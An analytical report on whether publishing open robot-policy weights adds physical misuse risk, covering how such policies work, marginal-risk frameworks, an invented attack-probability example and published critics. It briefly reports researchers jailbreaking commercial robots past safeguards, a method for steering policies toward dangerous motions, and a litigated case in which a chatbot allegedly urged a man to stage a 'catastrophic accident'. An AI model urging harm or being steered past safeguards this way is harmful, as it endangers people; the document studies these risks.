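# How much physical misuse risk do open robot policy weights add?

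## What an open robot policy is and what it can do alone

An action policy is a trained neural network that controls a robot. It takes in measurements from the robot's cameras and joint sensors, usually with an instruction in ordinary language, and computes the robot's next movements. Training sets the many numbers inside the network, called its weights. A policy has open weights when its developer posts them for anyone to download, run and modify. Since 2025, several companies, including Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA, Xiaomi and Runway, have released such policies for uses ranging from tidying bedrooms to warehouse work.

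Publishing a robot policy's weights lets a laboratory that could never afford the training start from someone else's model, and lets a robot maker inspect the model it is running. It also means that the developer no longer chooses the users. Robots can injure people and break things, which raises the question of how much a published policy would help someone who wanted to do either. A common answer is very little, because physical harm still takes a robot, a way to get it to the target and a good deal of engineering, and people can already drive robots by remote control. Whether that answer is right depends first on what the download contains.

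### From an instruction to a movement

Picture a robot arm at a table with a mug and a tray on it. Someone types "put the mug on the tray".

A camera beside the table takes a picture, and often a second camera on the robot's wrist takes another. Sensors called encoders measure the angle of each joint. The policy receives the written instruction, the pictures and the joint angles. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) writes this as π(Aₜ | l, oₜ, qₜ), where l is the instruction, oₜ is the image at time t and qₜ is the robot's joint state. The output Aₜ is a "chunk", meaning the next several actions. Each action is a short list of numbers, for example one target angle per joint.

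Policies differ in how they turn input into output. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a single network first produces a few words naming the next step, such as "pick up the mug", generating them piece by piece as a chatbot does. It then converts those words and the pictures into 50 joint commands that cover one second of motion. The joint commands come from a smaller component of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", which starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth path (a technique called flow matching). Other designs are simpler. OpenVLA, an earlier open policy, computes one step at a time from one outside camera and uses no joint readings.

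At this point nothing has moved, because the policy can produce only a list of numbers. The control stack, the software and electronics on the robot, turns those numbers into motion. It converts them into physical units and, if they describe where the hand should go, calculates the joint angles that would put it there. It keeps the motion within the robot's limits and passes targets to the servo loop, which repeatedly measures each joint's position and adjusts the motor until the joint reaches its target. Jayaraj (2026), in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, puts a common industrial servo loop at around 1,000 cycles a second. At π0.5's rate of 50 commands a second, such a loop would run about twenty times per command.

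The motors turn, the hand approaches the mug, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again. A robot can start the next cycle before it finishes a chunk. One policy tested in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) computes ten actions and executes eight of them before the next cycle.

The policy chooses the movement by working out where the mug is, which side to approach from, and when to close the fingers. This is the hard part, and it used to need a person. The control stack provides accuracy and limits, and the body provides reach and strength. Grip force, for example, can be set entirely outside the policy. The policies that Hwang and colleagues studied command the gripper to open or close, while the force is a setting on the gripper itself. On one industrial model it ranges from about 20 to 140 newtons. The same weights and the same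 "close" command could therefore hold the mug gently or crush it, depending on a setting that isn't in the download.

On its own, the file can run on a desktop computer. According to Jayaraj, the software that Physical Intelligence publishes for its models lists a requirement of a little over 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The file can also control an arm in a simulator, which is how researchers do much of their testing. It cannot move a real object without a robot.

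### Two kinds of policy

Most open policies of the past few years are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The developer starts with a model pretrained on images and text, which already connects the word "mug" with the look of mugs, and trains it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motion. The resulting policy has a broad grasp of instructions but a much weaker grasp of physics. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* explains that a model trained to describe pictures has never had to learn what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) also criticizes VLAs for having no representation of the consequences of the actions they output and no mechanism to abstain.

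A world action model instead starts from a video model, which is pretrained to predict how a scene will change. After further training, it predicts future video and the robot's actions together. Given the mug instruction, it generates the arm's path and a short clip of what the cameras should record if the arm follows that path.

World action models are attractive in practice because they can learn from video of people using their hands, which is plentiful. Recordings of robots are scarce and expensive because someone has to operate the robot. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that NVIDIA pretrained its newest world action model, GR00T 2, on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, compared with 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. NVIDIA also argues that a model that has already learned some physics needs fewer demonstrations to adapt to a new arm or gripper. NVIDIA has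 an interest in that conclusion because it sells the hardware these larger models run on, but the field is clearly moving toward them. Runway, a company known for video generation, has moved into robotics with the same approach.

A policy that can predict the consequences of a motion does not block harmful motions by itself. Somebody has to add a program that checks the predicted video clip and blocks the motion if necessary, and a person running the weights on their own computer can leave that program out.

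### What developers publish

In robotics, "open" can refer to weights, code, data or a robot design, and each helps a user in a different way. Weights provide a skill that has already been trained. Code runs the weights or trains them further. Data is useful mainly to someone with the computers to train a policy from it. A robot design is a plan for a body and contains no skill. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes a design of this kind, which NVIDIA announced in October 2026, although the same platform also includes datasets and simulation tools.

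Releases bundle these in various combinations. For Cosmos 3, the video model family behind its world action models, NVIDIA released the weights, datasets, training recipe, evaluation tools and serving software together, under a licence that permits commercial use. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2 as an open model on 9 November. By then 100,000 hours of the human video were already public, but 易 gives December as the planned date for the weights and code. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 18 November that the weights still had no licence. In the meantime, people who wanted an NVIDIA policy could use GR00T 2's predecessor, a VLA that NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.7* announcement offered in early access with commercial use permitted.

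The main open releases of 2025 and 2026 are these (a dash means unconfirmed):

| Policy | Developer | Date | Size | Licence | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | π0: paper 2024; π0.5: announced April 2025 | — (action expert in π0.5: 300 million parameters) | — | One-armed, two-armed and mobile robots |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | June 2025 | — | — | Aimed at affordable robots |
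| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi | Introduced July 2026; opened 5 August 2026 | — | — | Training data from several robot bodies |
| GR00T 2 | NVIDIA | Announced 9 November 2026; weights planned for December | — | None as of 18 November | YAM robot arm, among others |
| Praxis-1 | Runway | Introduced September 2026; opened 11 November 2026 | 27 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 | Legged humanoid, six-axis industrial arm, two-armed warehouse robot |

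Praxis-1 is the clearest case of a full release. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the package includes the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples from one's own robot). The Apache 2.0 software licence allows commercial use and modification and sets no conditions on the user's purpose. Xiaomi's release is similar. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes it as covering every step from training on a real robot to deployment.

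The last column lists robots on which somebody has made the policy work. The downloaded weights may not work on another machine of the same general shape. Runway's three, for example, are machines on which partner companies have run Praxis-1, and Runway says a single set of weights adapts to different bodies "with light fine-tuning".

### Same weights, different motion

The reason lies in the step where the control stack converts the policy's numerical outputs into physical units. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) examines this step.

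Many policies do not output centimetres or degrees. They output normalised numbers, which express a movement as a position within the range of movements in the training data. To recover the physical action, software looks up two values for each direction of motion: the 1st percentile in the training data (call it *low*) and the 99th (*high*). It then computes

action = low + z × (high − low),

where z is the number from the policy. Suppose z is 0.5. If the training movements ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, the hand stays where it is. If the software looks up the values for a different dataset, with movements from 0 to 6 centimetres, the same 0.5 moves the hand 3 centimetres. The weights are identical in both cases, and so is the policy's output. The lookup values sit in a separate settings file, and copying the wrong one from a neighbouring project is an easy mistake.

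Tai tested how much this matters in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Tai took recorded demonstrations that succeed, converted them to normalised numbers with the correct settings, converted them back with settings from a sibling dataset, and replayed them from the same starting position. In one group of tasks, 28 of 28 demonstrations worked with the right settings and 2 of 28 with the wrong ones. In another, the count fell from 26 to 0. Settings only a quarter of the way from right to wrong cut the 28 successes to 17, and halfway settings cut them to 7. The gripper still opened and closed exactly as before, but the arm was slightly out of place, which is enough to miss a mug handle.

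Tai argues that the weights are only one component of what a robot executes. The full policy also includes the image processing, the conversion settings and the controller's conventions, such as how many commands it accepts per second. A safety review that certifies only the weights therefore doesn't cover the full policy the robot runs.

Replays can establish only so much, because the demonstrations were fixed recordings and the arm could not use camera images to correct its errors. Hwang and colleagues ran live policies, also in simulation, and changed the hardware instead of the settings. π0.5 completed 108 of 120 attempts with the gripper from its training, but only 11 with a common industrial gripper on the same arm. None of the five policies they tested completed more than 30 of 120 attempts with any of three industrial grippers. Part of the problem was visual, since π0.5 succeeded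 only 8 times out of 120 when the researchers kept the original gripper's mechanics and changed only its appearance in the wrist camera. When they changed the arm and kept the gripper, π0.5 still completed 88 attempts.

These numbers probably overstate how fragile open policies are in general. The tested versions were specialised for one simulated arm, and a base model trained on many robot bodies may cope better. The numbers also assume that the user changes the hardware without making any corrections. Some corrections take little work and others take more, so a policy that needs correcting is not necessarily hard to correct.

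Even two robots of the same model can differ. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* describes how wear can leave a joint encoder with the wrong zero point. The joint then settles at the wrong angle, and the policy can't detect the error because the sensor reading is off by the same amount. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, describes a small four-legged robot with no fault that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet when given the mirror-image command to turn left, because its weight fell differently on its legs.

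### Misuse, accident and disobedience

Suppose now that the mug holds boiling water, and that it ends up in somebody's lap.

If the owner had loaded the wrong settings file, this was an accident. In all of Tai's failures, likewise, nobody tampers with the image, the instruction or the weights, and the robot still goes to the wrong place. If the owner gave the instruction in order to scald the person, or an outsider took control of the robot and did the same, it was misuse, whatever the owner wanted in the second case. If the owner sincerely asked for the mug on the tray and the equipment was in order, but the policy produced some other behaviour that its training had instilled, the robot acted against its user's wishes, which AI researchers call misalignment.

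The dispute over open weights and physical harm is about misuse, and evidence about accidents does not apply to it directly. The failures that cause accidents often make a policy less useful for misuse. A policy that fails when someone changes the gripper is a hazard in a kitchen, but it is also a poor tool for an attacker who needs a particular thing to happen in a particular place. An attacker who only wants an arm to swing at random does not need a trained policy. As policies become more reliable, such accidents should become rarer, while the policies become more useful to everyone who runs them, including people with bad intentions.

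Tai proposes checking that the conversion settings match the intended ones before the robot moves. This would prevent many accidents, but a malicious operator could use the same check to get the robot working. Speed and force limits in the control stack would do more to hinder misuse, at least where the person giving the instructions can't change them.

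## Marginal risk and the argument that open policies add little of it

The marginal risk of releasing a robot policy's weights is the difference between the harm people would do with the weights available and the harm they would do without them. For example, someone could use a published policy to make a robot arm tip boiling water over a neighbour. If the same person would otherwise have done this by steering the arm by remote control, the release added no harm. A count of all harms involving released policies would still include this case, so it would overstate the marginal risk.

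Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open foundation models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already pose. Foundation models are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had language and image models in mind, but their definition does not depend on what a model outputs. "Marginal" here means additional, not small, which they have had to clarify for readers who thought they were calling the risk low.

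They give no formula, but one follows from the definition:

marginal risk = Σ (probability with release − probability without release) × severity

The marginal risk of a release is a sum over harmful scenarios, such as an injury to a particular person or damage to a building. Each scenario adds its severity multiplied by the difference between its probability with the release and its probability without it. Both probabilities cover the same period, such as a year, and severity needs a common unit, such as the number of people badly hurt. A severe scenario adds nothing if it is equally likely with or without the release, so a milder one can matter more if the release makes it much more likely.

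### Six steps for assessing it

Nobody can look these probabilities up. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for reasoning about them, which they adapt from threat modelling in computer security. Applied to robots, the steps look like this:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the harm, the way someone would bring it about, and who that someone is. "Robots could hurt people" is too vague. A lone person with one robot arm and an armed group with a budget are different threats and need separate answers.
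2. Describe the existing risk. How much of this harm happens already, or could happen, without any open model?
3. Describe the existing defences. For robots these include locked doors, emergency stops and the criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. With the existing risks and defences in view, the assessor asks what the open model changes. The comparison can be with the world as it is or with a more restricted release, such as a model that people can use only through the developer's servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a restricted release is safe, because people also get round the safeguards on closed models.
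5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defences change in response to threats, and open models may help to build them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any guess about how fast the models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies covered subjects from phishing emails to bioweapons. Kapoor and colleagues consider the six insufficient to show an added risk, but do not call them wrong. An incomplete study also cannot show that there is no added risk.

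They also worked through two cases themselves. In one, an attacker uses an open language model to search software for flaws. Automated tools for this had existed for years, defenders could run the same models on their own code, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk low. (That was in February 2024, and language models have become far more capable since, so the case is more useful now as an illustration of the method than as a verdict.)

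The other case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make it, but that takes skill. Once somebody has adapted an open image model to a particular person and shared it, people with no skill can easily produce such pictures, and many image models run on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues point to several real incidents with clear harm and judged the marginal risk considerable.

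The Photoshop case gives reason to doubt that remote control already makes the marginal risk of open robot policies low. An older method keeps marginal risk low only if it serves the same people about as well and about as often. The comparison is limited, though, because an image model needs only a computer, whereas a robot policy is useless until someone has bought a robot, put it in place and made it work.

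Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only the threats somebody has thought of and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. A finding of considerable marginal risk is therefore not by itself a reason to withhold the weights.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone wants to use a robot to injure a particular person and can control it either with an open policy or by teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot from a distance in real time. Either way, the attacker has to complete four steps: obtain a suitable robot, get it to the target, make the control method work on that robot (integration), and have the robot perform the motion during the attack (execution). The numbers below are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

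| Control method | Hardware | Site access | Integration | Execution | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.006 |
| Teleoperation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.063 |

Teleoperation is about ten times as likely to succeed as using the policy. An attacker who knows this will choose teleoperation whether or not the policy is released, so the chance of harm is 0.063 either way and the marginal risk is zero.

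Suppose a better policy is released and integration rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of success with the policy doubles to 0.012. Attackers still prefer teleoperation, so the person at risk is no worse off, although a comparison with only the old policy would suggest that the danger had doubled. Even effortless integration (1.0) would raise the policy's chance of success only to 0.06, still below teleoperation's. The release adds risk only if the policy also gets better at the task itself. If integration and execution both reach 0.8, the policy succeeds 0.096 of the time and attackers switch to it. The release then adds 0.033 to the chance of harm per attempt, or roughly one extra injury in thirty attempts.

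Hardware and site access have the same values in both rows, so they do not affect which method an attacker prefers, but they limit how much a release can add to the chance of success. Even a flawless policy would succeed only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the time, so a release could add at most 0.15 − 0.063 = 0.087 to the probability of success per attempt. If robots became so common that the hardware figure rose to 1, that limit would double.

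Real attackers vary more than this. If one in ten had no way to teleoperate a robot, the policy would raise that group's chance of success from zero to 0.006 and the average across all attackers by 0.0006. Real attackers are also less well informed. One who overrates the policy and uses it instead of teleoperation becomes less likely to succeed, so in that case the release would reduce the harm. The table also omits all methods that involve no robot. These belong in the baseline because a person who wants to hurt somebody usually has simpler means.

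The table's biggest omission is the number of attempts. It starts from a person who has already decided to try, but a release could persuade more people to try or let one person make several attempts at once. A teleoperator generally drives one robot at a time, whereas someone with a working policy might start eleven and walk away. Eleven attempts at 0.006 expected injuries each give 0.066, slightly more than the single teleoperated attempt, even though the policy causes a tenth as many per attempt. A substitute such as teleoperation can therefore be more effective per attempt and still cause less harm in total, although this comparison favors the policy because eleven robots are much harder to obtain and place than one.

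### The argument in four premises

The low-marginal-risk argument, in full, goes like this:

1. Hardware: physical harm takes a suitable robot, and downloading a policy does not provide one.
2. Site access: the robot has to reach the person or thing it is to harm, and the policy does not get it there.
3. Engineering effort: making a policy work on a particular robot in a particular place takes skilled work, and publishing the weights leaves most of that work to the user.
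4. Existing substitutes: anyone who can manage all of this could do the same harm by teleoperation or by scripted control (motion that follows steps programmed in advance), and so gains little from the policy.

Therefore, publishing the weights adds little to the risk of physical harm.

The four premises affect marginal risk in different ways, because marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a release and the risk without it. Treating them as successive barriers that each make harm a bit less likely describes total risk well, but not this difference. Hardware and site access constrain every method of controlling a robot, including existing ones, so they limit how much risk a release can add, as in the example. If that limit is close to zero, they are enough by themselves to show that the release adds little risk. Otherwise, they leave open how close the added risk comes to the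 limit.

The premise about substitutes is enough by itself to show that open policies add little risk if teleoperation and scripts work as well as a policy for every attacker, every kind of harm and any number of attempts. If they work less well for some people or purposes, the conclusion also depends on the engineering effort being too great for those people to get the policy working.

These two premises are in slight tension. Some of the work needed to make a robot do anything useful, such as mounting it, powering it and connecting its controller, is the same for a policy and for teleoperation. The more of the difficulty lies in that shared work, the harder teleoperation is too, and the less it can serve as the easy alternative. The argument is consistent only if the difficult engineering is specific to the policy.

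The hardware and access premises also depend on the assumption that the attacker must supply the robot, which becomes less obvious as other people's robots spread through homes and workplaces.

### Palma's physical bottlenecks

Few people have defended the whole argument in print. Steven Palma of Hugging Face defends part of it in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026). Hugging Face has a stake in the answer because it hosts open models and develops LeRobot, a free software library for robot learning. Palma writes that the question of whether accessible robotics will help people with bad intentions comes up at almost every robotics conference.

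Palma replies that publishing code does not give people robots. "You cannot download actuators, batteries, manufacturing capacity, supply chains," Palma writes, adding precision hardware and industrial expertise. Hardware can take months to obtain, even when the software downloads in seconds. LeRobot provides learning frameworks, research tools and datasets, but Palma thinks the hard parts of building sophisticated machines "stay hard" whether or not the research is open. On this argument, any controls should apply to the hardware.

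This combines the hardware premise with a version of the premise about engineering effort. The essay doesn't discuss getting a robot to a target, or using teleoperation or scripts instead of the open weights. Without a comparison to such substitutes, the bottlenecks show that physical misuse is difficult, which is a claim about total risk. They don't show how much of the remaining risk comes from releasing the weights.

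Palma is surely right that downloading LeRobot does not give anyone "a fleet of advanced robots", but an attacker may not need a fleet, or need to build anything, if one ordinary robot from a shop will do. Palma also counts expertise among the things nobody can download, yet trained weights can be downloaded, and they contain skill that an attacker would otherwise need expertise to supply. Hugging Face publishes models, datasets and reference hardware so that anyone can reproduce and build on the work, and it recently released a blueprint for a robot system that folds T-shirts. If the blueprint saves a student months of effort, it has made some of the hard parts easier for everyone. Palma could correctly answer that a blueprint does not supply a motor, but that supports only the claim about hardware, not the claim about expertise.

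Much of the essay concerns the benefits of openness, which a marginal-risk assessment leaves out by design. Palma argues that outside researchers, regulators and journalists can examine an open system, and that secrecy hampers them more than it hampers bad actors, who don't wait for permission. Palma also worries about homes and hospitals full of robots that only a few companies understand. These could be good reasons to publish weights even if doing so added some risk. Palma does not argue against all rules, and accepts that export controls and weapons treaties apply to robotics.

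### What research papers declare

Robot-learning researchers more often address misuse in a few lines at the back of a paper. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors complete a checklist. Under "Safeguards", they state how they have protected any data or models with a high risk for misuse. The checklist's examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer "N/A", which under the guidelines means the paper poses no such risks.

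Many answers stay close to those examples. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that its released manipulation policy is not a generative model, a scraped dataset or anything else that poses a high risk for misuse, but gives no reason for the last part. *PACE* (2026), which accompanies a release of trained policies for specific tasks, states that the release includes no high-risk models, also without a reason. *CSO* (2026) has a one-line denial of the same kind, and *ALAM* (2026) adds only that the evaluation took place on standard benchmarks and in controlled robot settings. *DynamicVLA* (2026) states that it releases no dual-use models "of the kind highlighted in the checklist". This is accurate because the checklist does not mention robots, but it gives little information about whether someone could misuse the model.

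Three other papers do give reasons. *Humanoid Horizon* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) says that its models work only in simulation. *Lift, See, Act* (Ge, Ding et al., 2026) says that it releases no "deployed robotic systems that directly enable misuse", which is about as close as any of these answers comes to the hardware premise. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a paper on models that predict and score video of robots at work, gives the most informative answer. The researchers consider the risk low because they trained the models only on one arm at a table and because the models cannot generate faces or people. They would reconsider whether to restrict access if the project grew to cover more kinds of robot body. That standard would call for at least considering restrictions on Praxis-1, which already runs on three very different robots.

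Some of the papers also mention precautions taken in their own experiments. *DynamicVLA* describes limits on where the robot may move and a routine that aborts the motion when the model predicts something unsafe, but these protect only the people in the laboratory.

Eight papers are a small sample, and their answers come from a submission form, where a full account of misuse can't fairly be expected. "No high risk" is very probably correct for a small policy tuned to one simulated benchmark. But these answers should not count as support for the low-marginal-risk argument, which claims that the release adds little to the risk. That could be true even if the risk is high, and false even if the risk is low. None of the answers mentions teleoperation or compares the released policy with what an attacker could do otherwise. *RoboAlign-R1* comes closest, noting that its videos come from datasets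 that were already public.

Some researchers do acknowledge a risk. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of how VLAs work internally, lists steering a model "for malicious intent" as a possible harm of the work. The release consists of tools for analysing existing policies, and users must get the weights of those policies separately. The researchers do not believe that anyone could use the tools to attack real robots.

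Du and Song (2025) write in *DynaGuide* that bad actors could use their method to steer off-the-shelf robot policies toward dangerous behaviour. The method steers a finished policy without retraining it. A second model predicts where a planned motion will lead, compares the prediction with pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes, and adjusts the motion toward the wanted ones. In simulated tasks with drawers, switches and doors, the steered policy did what Du and Song wanted 70% of the time on average. They also steered a publicly available cup-grasping policy on a real arm, making it prefer cups of a chosen colour. They got the same policy to reach for a computer mouse, although it could not pick the mouse up.

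To steer the real arm, Du and Song recorded 500 new demonstrations and combined them with public data, so their result leaves much of the engineering premise intact. Their suggestion that developers could keep malicious behaviour out of the training data is less convincing. The example of the mug of boiling water doesn't require malicious training data, only a policy that can put a mug where someone asks, and that skill is what makes the policy worth publishing.

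### The case that openness adds risk

Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, a programme director at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, challenge the argument that open policies add little risk on engineering grounds in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). They write that open models increasingly work across robot bodies and sensors, which makes them more "misuse-ready" because misusing them takes less engineering effort. If they are right, the effort that is supposed to hold attackers back shrinks with each generation of models, as a direct result of the progress developers are trying to make.

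They also dispute the hardware premise. Nuclear and biological weapons remain out of reach for all but a few well-resourced actors. They argue that any motivated person or group could assemble a mobile weapon system from open designs, open software and ordinary commercial parts. Their evidence comes mainly from drones. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones on an open flight-control program that anyone can download, and Islamic State has for years combined commercial drones with open-source software.

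These cases show that armed groups obtain and use open robotics software. They are weaker evidence about action policies, because the software is conventional flight control rather than a trained policy of the kind that moves a mug. A drone can also fly to its target, which an arm on a table cannot do. Righetti and Boulanin themselves call the falling price of commercial drones the main enabling factor in Ukraine, which suggests that hardware was the constraint until it became cheap.

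Righetti and Boulanin assess risk differently from Kapoor and colleagues. They recommend scoring the likelihood of misuse and the severity of harm from 1 to 3 each, then multiplying the two scores. Likelihood depends on how mature the work is and the form in which it is published, and severity depends on who is harmed and whether the harm stays local or repeats on a large scale. A mature, well-documented package scores higher than a theoretical paper, and drone software scores higher than an open surgical robot because a drone can spread harm further. This is a sensible way to rank projects by total risk, but it does not account for what attackers could do without the release, so a project could score 9 out of 9 and still add no risk. Righetti and Boulanin do not conclude that roboticists should stop publishing, and they call indiscriminate closing "a very damaging response".

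*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that launched in 2026, raises a different worry. To cause physical harm, an AI system usually has to persuade a human to act for it, and a capable robot would remove that need. The institute cites a case now in litigation in which Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit near an airport. The man waited for a truck that never came, and went home.

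This worry is mostly about misalignment, but a similar one applies to human attackers. A person who needs help to commit a crime has to find an accomplice, who can refuse, demand money or talk to the police. Teleoperation can replace the accomplice's hands, but every robot still needs someone at the controls. A policy that works unattended would replace the operator too, so the premise that attackers already have good substitutes for open weights is weakest for the number of attempts they can make.

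The institute also points out that robots tend to carry their own computers because they cannot rely on a connection that may be slow or broken. Chatbot makers can monitor requests on their servers and refuse them, but a model on board a robot is harder to secure, and its user may be able to train the guardrails away. All of this applies to open weights, and much of it applies to closed ones too. If companies ship closed policies inside robots that customers take home, those policies are less secure than a chatbot on a server, so publishing weights adds less risk than it would if closed policies stayed on servers.

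The institute concedes that it would "certainly" be easier today for the leading AI systems to get people to do things in the physical world than to do them with a robot. It expects this to change soon, given the billions of dollars going into general-purpose robots.

In their NeurIPS position paper *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) put malicious physical harm among the main risks of AI-controlled robots. Their immediate concern is robots already on sale, some of which researchers have jailbroken, using carefully chosen instructions to get past the built-in safeguards. Perlo and colleagues warn that this could let malicious people cause collisions and worse. They add that VLAs increase the danger because an attacker could trigger a harmful motion through either the instruction or the visible scene.

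Perlo and colleagues do not claim that publishing weights adds to this risk. They mention open resources from companies such as Physical Intelligence only as something that might speed technical progress. Their evidence partly supports the low-marginal-risk argument, because if an attacker can talk a commercial robot into doing harm, that robot is part of the baseline and a downloaded policy adds less to it. But their analysis of existing defences challenges the argument. The EU's Machinery Regulation, for example, requires safety testing and forbids a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Perlo and colleagues argue that nobody yet has a workable way to certify a general-purpose robot that moves freely through homes and shops. Such rules bind manufacturers, and a malicious owner can ignore them.

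None of these critics shows that an open policy currently gives an attacker something that teleoperation does not. Their case is better as a forecast, especially since, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, a developer cannot take back published weights. A release decision therefore has to account for every year in which the weights remain useful. Robots may get cheaper in that time, and other people may publish tools that make the same policy easier to adapt. An integration figure of 0.1 on the day of release could rise to 0.6 three years later, even if the weights stay the same.

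The forecast also has a weakness, because by the time robots are cheap and the tools are good, newer policies will probably have replaced the old one, and an attacker would have little reason to use it. The marginal risk of a single release should therefore fall as it ages, even if the combined risk from all releases keeps growing. How quickly it falls depends on whether developers keep publishing their best policies, and no single developer controls that.

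## Hardware and access to the target as barriers

In the invented example, an attacker had a 0.5 chance of obtaining a suitable robot and a 0.3 chance of getting it to the target. The real chances depend on the robot, the building and the attacker. The case for hardware and access as barriers looks strongest when the attacker has to supply the robot, because a robot taken over from someone else may already be at the target.

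### Four robots a person could buy

The cheapest is the SO-101, a desktop arm that Hugging Face designed with The Robot Studio. Anyone can download the plans, according to heise online's *Hugging Face reveals construction plans for 100-dollar AI robot arm*, so a buyer can print the plastic parts and order the rest. Less handy buyers can get a kit, such as the one OpenELAB lists for the arm's predecessor in *Seeed Studio SO-ARM100 Low-Cost AI Arm Servo Motor Kit for LeRobot*. The SO-101 reaches about 50 centimetres and lifts about 500 grams, according to Robotics Center's *SO-101 Robot Arm*. It can sort small objects on a table, but a full ceramic mug is probably too heavy for it.

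The Franka Research 3, a laboratory arm, could easily handle the mug. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2025) lists seven joints, a force sensor in each, and a reach of 85 centimetres. The arm weighs nearly 18 kilograms and must be mounted upright, so it can only harm someone who comes within that reach.

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes two cheap robots that can walk. One, the Go2, has four legs, weighs 15 kilograms and is about the size of a dog. It has no hand, so it can carry things or run into them but can't pick anything up unless the owner adds an arm. Sellers give different figures for how much it can carry. Robotics Center lists 4 kilograms, CRK Photo Imaging's *Unitree Go2 Robotic Quadruped* lists 7 or 8 depending on the version, and Frauenheim's *Unitree Go2* lists a maximum of 10.

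The R1 is a humanoid 1.23 metres tall. It has arms, but the two versions with a published price don't come with dexterous hands, so they can walk up to the mug but can't grasp it. Unitree offers the hands only as an option on the EDU version, which is aimed at developers and priced on request.

| Robot | Price | Load | Battery | Delivery | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (hobby arm) | From $100; up to $500 assembled | About 0.5 kg | None | Predecessor's kit ships within 72 hours | heise online, Robotics Center, OpenELAB |
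| Franka Research 3 (research arm) | 25,000 before VAT, presumably euros | 3 kg | None | — | Franka Robotics, reseller |
| Go2 (quadruped) | $2,800, plus $399–1,000 shipping | 4–10 kg | 1–2 hours | Ships within a month | Unitree, Frauenheim |
| R1 (humanoid) | $4,900 or $5,900, before tax and shipping | About 2 kg per arm | About 1 hour | Immediate in June 2026 | Unitree, Chinese state media |

The reseller price for the research arm comes from WiredWorkers' *Franka Research 3*. Delivery can be slow for arms of this class. RBTX's *Fairino FR3* lists a delivery time of seven to eight weeks for another maker's arm that also lifts 3 kilograms.

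The advertised prices of the walking robots understate what someone would pay to run a downloaded policy on one, because the policy has to control the joints and the cheap versions don't let owners install their own control software. RoboStore's *Unitree Go2 Pro AI Quadruped Robot Dog* lists the Pro from $3,750 and marks it as not supporting this. A version that does costs $5,799 in 4GLTEMall's *Unitree Go2 X Robot Dog*, and the EDU version costs $13,900 in Top3DShop's *Unitree Robotics Go2 Edu*. The gap is wider for the G1, a slightly larger humanoid than the R1. Robotics Center sells it from $18,400, while an MIT laboratory recorded a quote of $60,000 for an EDU model with force-controlled hands.

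Every R1 comes with a manual controller, so someone who only wants to steer the robot by hand can buy the cheap version. The invented example used the same hardware figure for teleoperation and the policy, which understated the policy's hardware barrier for walking robots.

This surcharge may not last. CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) describes a newer R1 with two arms and a fixed or wheeled base instead of legs. Owners can program every version of it, and hobby arms have always been programmable.

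### Prices since 2024

China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), citing company filings, reports that Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 593,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. The average price therefore fell by 72%, while the average cost of making one fell by only 15% between 2023 and late 2025, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan. Most of the price drop must come from thinner margins and from customers buying smaller models, rather than from cheaper manufacturing. Unitree still has plenty of room to cut prices further. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that the company earned a gross margin of 67% on the G1 even after lowering its price from over $50,000 to $27,300.

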